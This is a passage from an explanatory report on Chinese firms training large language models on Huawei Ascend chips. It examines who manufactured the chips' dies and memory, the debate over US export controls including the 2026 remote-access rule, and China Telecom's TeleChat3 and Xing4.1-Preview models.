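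Whether Meituan's claim to be first contradicts China Telecom's depends on the wording. As Reuters reports it, the claim is that LongCat-2.0 is the world's first trillion-parameter system trained and run entirely on a 50,000-chip cluster of Chinese processors. China Telecom never claimed a cluster that large, and it said nothing about putting its unnamed model into service. Caixin calls LongCat-2.0 an industry first for a system of its size. *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026), by Trivium China, a firm that follows Chinese policy, calls it the largest model so far to complete its training on Chinese-made chips. Caixin's and Trivium's descriptions are both compatible with an earlier model of one trillion parameters.

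A broader claim that nobody had trained a trillion-parameter model on Chinese chips before Meituan would conflict with TeleAI's 2024 announcement and with the 1,119-billion-parameter TeleChat3 model of 2025. The 2025 model is the stronger counterexample because Liu and colleagues published its dimensions and named its hardware.

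## Were the chips Chinese-made, and what does the case show about export controls?

Huawei designed the Ascend 910B, but several companies usually share the work of making such a chip. A contract manufacturer makes the dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits. A memory company supplies the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packaging firm joins the parts together. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, the original Ascend 910 combined a processor die, an input-output die, four stacks of memory and two dummy dies.

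### Who made the dies?

Either SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, or TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips, could have made the 910B. Since 2020 Huawei has needed a US licence to buy from TSMC, so it was natural to assume that SMIC made the chip. Tom's Hardware compared photographs of the 910B's die with those of the older, TSMC-made Ascend 910 and described the newer die as "allegedly" SMIC's. The photographs show that Huawei had redesigned the chip with fewer cores, but not who made it.

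Less than a month after TeleAI's announcement, Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported that TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, had found a TSMC-made chip in Huawei's 910B. This cast doubt on the assumption that Huawei's chips were Chinese-made, though Bloomberg relied on unnamed people who knew of an unpublished report. The Straits Times' *US alerted by TSMC of possible use of its chip by Huawei* (2024) cites a source who said that TSMC had itself alerted the US government. Better evidence came in 2025, after a teardown of the newer 910C. Notebookcheck, a hardware site, quotes TSMC as replying that the 910C contained the same die that TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, so TSMC no longer disputed that it had made the die.

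Huawei told Bloomberg that it had produced no chips through TSMC since the 2020 restrictions took effect, and that it had "never launched the 910B chip". The second statement can only be true in a narrow sense, since Baidu ordered more than 1,000 of these chips in 2023.

Suspicion fell on Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Reuters reported that TSMC had stopped shipping to Sophgo because chips Sophgo had ordered matched the one in the 910B, but Reuters could not find out how the chip had reached Huawei. Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei, according to TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024).

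Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies for Huawei's shell companies, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, puts the number above 2.9 million. It also estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and it expected Huawei to ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs.

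A 910C contains two 910B dies, so the processors for both years would need about 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. If a quarter of the 910Cs failed during packaging, as industry sources told CSIS, the total could reach 2.8 million. By SemiAnalysis's count, TSMC's dies alone could have covered two years of Ascend production. According to SemiAnalysis, SMIC made some of the dies but struggled to get production going.

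### Where the memory came from

The chips' high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was probably foreign. Notebookcheck reports that the 2025 teardown found HBM from two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, in Huawei's 910C. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei had stockpiled enough HBM for at least a year of production, mostly from Samsung and possibly through shell companies. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security did not restrict HBM exports until December 2024, and the plan had leaked months earlier, which gave Huawei time to stock up. China Telecom's Shanghai cluster opened in March 2024, when Chinese companies were still at an early stage with HBM.

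No public evidence shows which company made the dies in the Shanghai cluster. Eight thousand 910Bs need 8,000 processor dies, which is 0.4 percent of the lower estimate of TSMC's deliveries, and SMIC could also have made that many. Wang and colleagues describe the servers and the network but don't name a die manufacturer. TeleAI's phrase "domestic computing power" is defensible for Huawei servers whichever company made the dies. No evidence supports the stronger claim that Chinese factories made both the chips and their memory, and the available evidence suggests that factories outside China made the memory.

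An independent laboratory could settle this by opening some of the processors that failed during training.

### Did the controls fail?

The answer would matter for US policy. Critics of the export controls argue that restricted chips still reach China, or that the controls push China to replace American technology sooner. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025, though Nvidia loses sales because of them. The law professor Angela Zhang argued that by limiting China's access to chips, the United States had "inadvertently spurred its innovation", a claim that CSIS quotes but disputes.

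*Can China's chips power its AI boom?* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes China Telecom's tender for about 5,248 AI servers as a real-world test and concludes that homegrown chips are "increasingly capable of supporting the country's AI industry". The tender is weak evidence for this, because up to five suppliers could win contracts and the article names none of them. The article's better example is a computing centre in Wuxi, where 2,000 processors from the Chinese firm Moore Threads were running close to full capacity.

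TeleAI's switch from Nvidia A100s to Ascend chips looks like the substitution that critics of export controls describe, but China Telecom is state-owned and also had other reasons to switch. According to CSIS, the Communist Party had ordered government agencies and many state-owned enterprises to stop using foreign technology within three years, and Huawei was preparing to benefit when the 2020 restrictions cut it off from TSMC. Nvidia got the business instead. The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 probably sped up China Telecom's switch, but it might have bought Ascend chips earlier if Huawei could have kept using TSMC openly.

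What the case shows about export controls depends on who made the dies. If SMIC did, TeleAI's run is an example of Chinese industry replacing a foreign supplier. If TSMC did, Huawei still needed a foreign factory and got around the law to use one. An analyst in The Korea Times' *TSMC tech in Huawei's AI chips raises questions about 'porous' supply chain* (2024) took the TSMC finding as proof that US sanctions were "porous".

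Supporters of controls can reply that leaks are a reason to enforce them better. CSIS makes this argument and calls aggressive rules with large loopholes the worst option. The United States tried to close this loophole in January 2025. Chip factories must now presume that an advanced processor falls under the controls unless they can show otherwise, for example because the chip's designer has approved status (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Huawei's stock of dies is less useful than a steady supply because Huawei cannot replenish it, but it is still large, at two million or more.

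### How much can one training run prove?

Supporters also argue that the controls are meant to limit how many good chips China has, and that one successful training run is little evidence of whether they do. The size of the Shanghai cluster supports their argument. An Ascend 910B has a peak speed of about 376 trillion operations per second, compared with roughly 990 trillion for Nvidia's H100, so the cluster had the peak speed of about 3,000 H100s. According to CSIS, the largest AI cluster operating in early 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had 200,000 H100s.

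The chips China Telecom used were also unavailable to others. Its 8,000 chips were more than a quarter of the number ByteDance had received by July 2024. MERICS doubted that the carriers could compete in AI models without private partners, and its analyst Rebecca Arcesati warned that their efforts could "hamper the efficient use of the limited computing power available". China Telecom's success therefore does not show that there were enough chips, and its use of them may have worsened the shortage for stronger developers.

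Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in July 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. He also said that US restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power to get the same result. CSIS takes this as a sign that the controls work.

CSIS responds to the idea that controls spur innovation with three arguments: American companies were pursuing efficiency too, China might be further ahead without the controls, and every scarce Nvidia chip that China could not buy went to someone else. The third is hard to dispute for the years when Nvidia could not meet demand. The second is weaker because no Chinese success could disprove it. Supporters of the controls can always say that China would have done even better without them. Critics have the same problem when they credit the controls with progress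 that Chinese companies might have made anyway.

TeleAI's experience does weaken the sceptics' case on software. CSIS cites a newspaper report that even Huawei employees found the company's AI software "difficult and unstable to use", and industry sources who said DeepSeek thought it would take years to become a viable alternative to Nvidia's. By then TeleAI had already finished a large model on Ascend chips. But TeleAI had more help from Huawei than most customers can expect. The TeleChat3 report by Liu and colleagues lists seventeen Huawei employees as co-authors.

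### TeleChat3 and Xing4.1-Preview

China Telecom kept training on Ascend chips, which is better evidence than a single announcement. The table lists its main models since 2024.

| Model | Parameters | In use per token | Training chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat2-115B (2024) | 115 billion | All | Up to about 8,000 Ascend, almost certainly 910B |
| TeleChat3-105B (2025) | 105 billion | 4.7 billion | Ascend 910B |
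| TeleChat3, largest version (2025) | 1,119 billion | About 36 billion | 8,192 Ascend |
| Xing4.1-Preview (2026) | 285 billion | 17 billion | 8,192 Ascend 910C |

The 105-billion-parameter TeleChat3 took much less computation to train than its size suggests. RCR Wireless reports 15 trillion tokens of training text, processed in Shanghai's Lingang district. The same formula as before gives about 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a sixteenth of the figure for TeleChat2-115B. China Telecom said the series approached advanced international levels, but RCR Wireless found no direct comparison with GPT-5 or Claude and advised scepticism.

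Xing4.1-Preview, which China Telecom released in November 2026, shows more of what it takes to work with Huawei's chips. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), by the company's Xingchen AGI Lab, describes the 910C as strong at multiplying matrices but weaker at other calculations and at moving data to and from its memory. Every layer of a model adds some of this slower work, such as deciding which experts should process a token.

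The lab therefore cut the number of layers from 60 to 45, made each expert a third wider and sent each token to eight experts instead of six. The total size stayed about the same, and training became roughly 10 percent faster. Removing pipeline parallelism, which TeleAI had used in 2024, increased speed by another 16.1 percent. Assigning training threads and background tasks to separate parts of the servers' general-purpose processors added 5 to 10 percent on 8,192 chips, but only 1 to 2 percent on 512. The lab attributed the difference to the way one delayed machine can hold up all the others.

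Developers make such adjustments on Nvidia hardware too. DeepSeek's methods suited the slow links between its H800s so well that CSIS cites them as strong evidence that it used those chips. China Telecom's design choices are similar evidence for the 910C, since they would make little sense for a model secretly trained on something else. However, the lab's figures for running the finished model with different attention designs come from a Huawei simulation, and the lab admits they may be optimistic.

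The Chinese testing organisation SuperCLUE gave Xing4.1-Preview 96.2 points for agent tasks and 73.3 for programming in November 2026, third place in both, according to 量子位. Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026) points out that each ranking had only six models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash shared first place for agent tasks, according to 智东西's *国芯训国模，真交卷了* (2026). Developers normally use the name "Flash" for their lighter models, so Xing4.1-Preview is evidently competitive in that class. How it compares with the strongest models is unclear, but anyone can test it, because China Telecom published the weights.

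Huawei confirmed on its official account that Xing4.1-Preview was trained on 8,192 NPUs in Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD systems, according to 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026). As in 2024, it is unclear who manufactured the chips. The only 910C with public teardown results contained Taiwanese dies and South Korean memory. Huawei may have used more SMIC dies since then, but nobody has shown what is inside these 8,192 NPUs.

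The number of chips in China Telecom's largest known runs has barely changed since 2024, though each 910C has twice as many processor dies as a 910B. The company may be able to use more chips than this. *TeleChat to Xing4* describes the 8,192 cards as part of a larger production cluster, and IT之家 reports that the company has six domestic clusters on the scale of ten thousand cards each. The lab is now training trillion-parameter models on Ascend chips.

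### The position in late 2026

The US both eased and tightened its export controls during 2026. In January the government stopped presuming it would refuse licences to sell China certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, and began deciding case by case. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions include sufficient supply in the United States and independent testing there. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that favours keeping the controls, considers the H200 far better for training than any other chip available in China.

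In November the government also barred Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in other countries. They had been able to do so because the controls covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post estimate that such access was equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2026 and would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

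While China Telecom was training on domestic chips, other Chinese companies were renting more American computing power than Huawei could produce in a year, so Huawei could not easily have replaced it. DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C delivers about 60 percent of an H100's performance when running finished models. At that rate, and if a 910B counts as half a 910C, the Ascend output that SemiAnalysis expected for 2025 was equal to roughly 440,000 H100s.

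The new rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, wherever it is, that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops.

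The rule also requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of diversion to China. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. It is too early to know how much access Chinese developers will lose, because the 90 days run until mid-February 2027.

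Estimates of China's own capacity support the case for controls. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the performance of each company's chips by the number it makes, and estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among China's largest. They estimate that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest site, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. This second comparison is between two sites, not the two countries' total capacity.

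The critics still have a point about Huawei. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, cites two press reports from November. One describes a "dire future" for Chinese AI companies as they lose access to American chips and models, and the other calls Huawei central to China's AI effort. Companies that can no longer rent Nvidia chips abroad will have to compete for Huawei's limited output, which gives Huawei more customers and more money to improve its chips.
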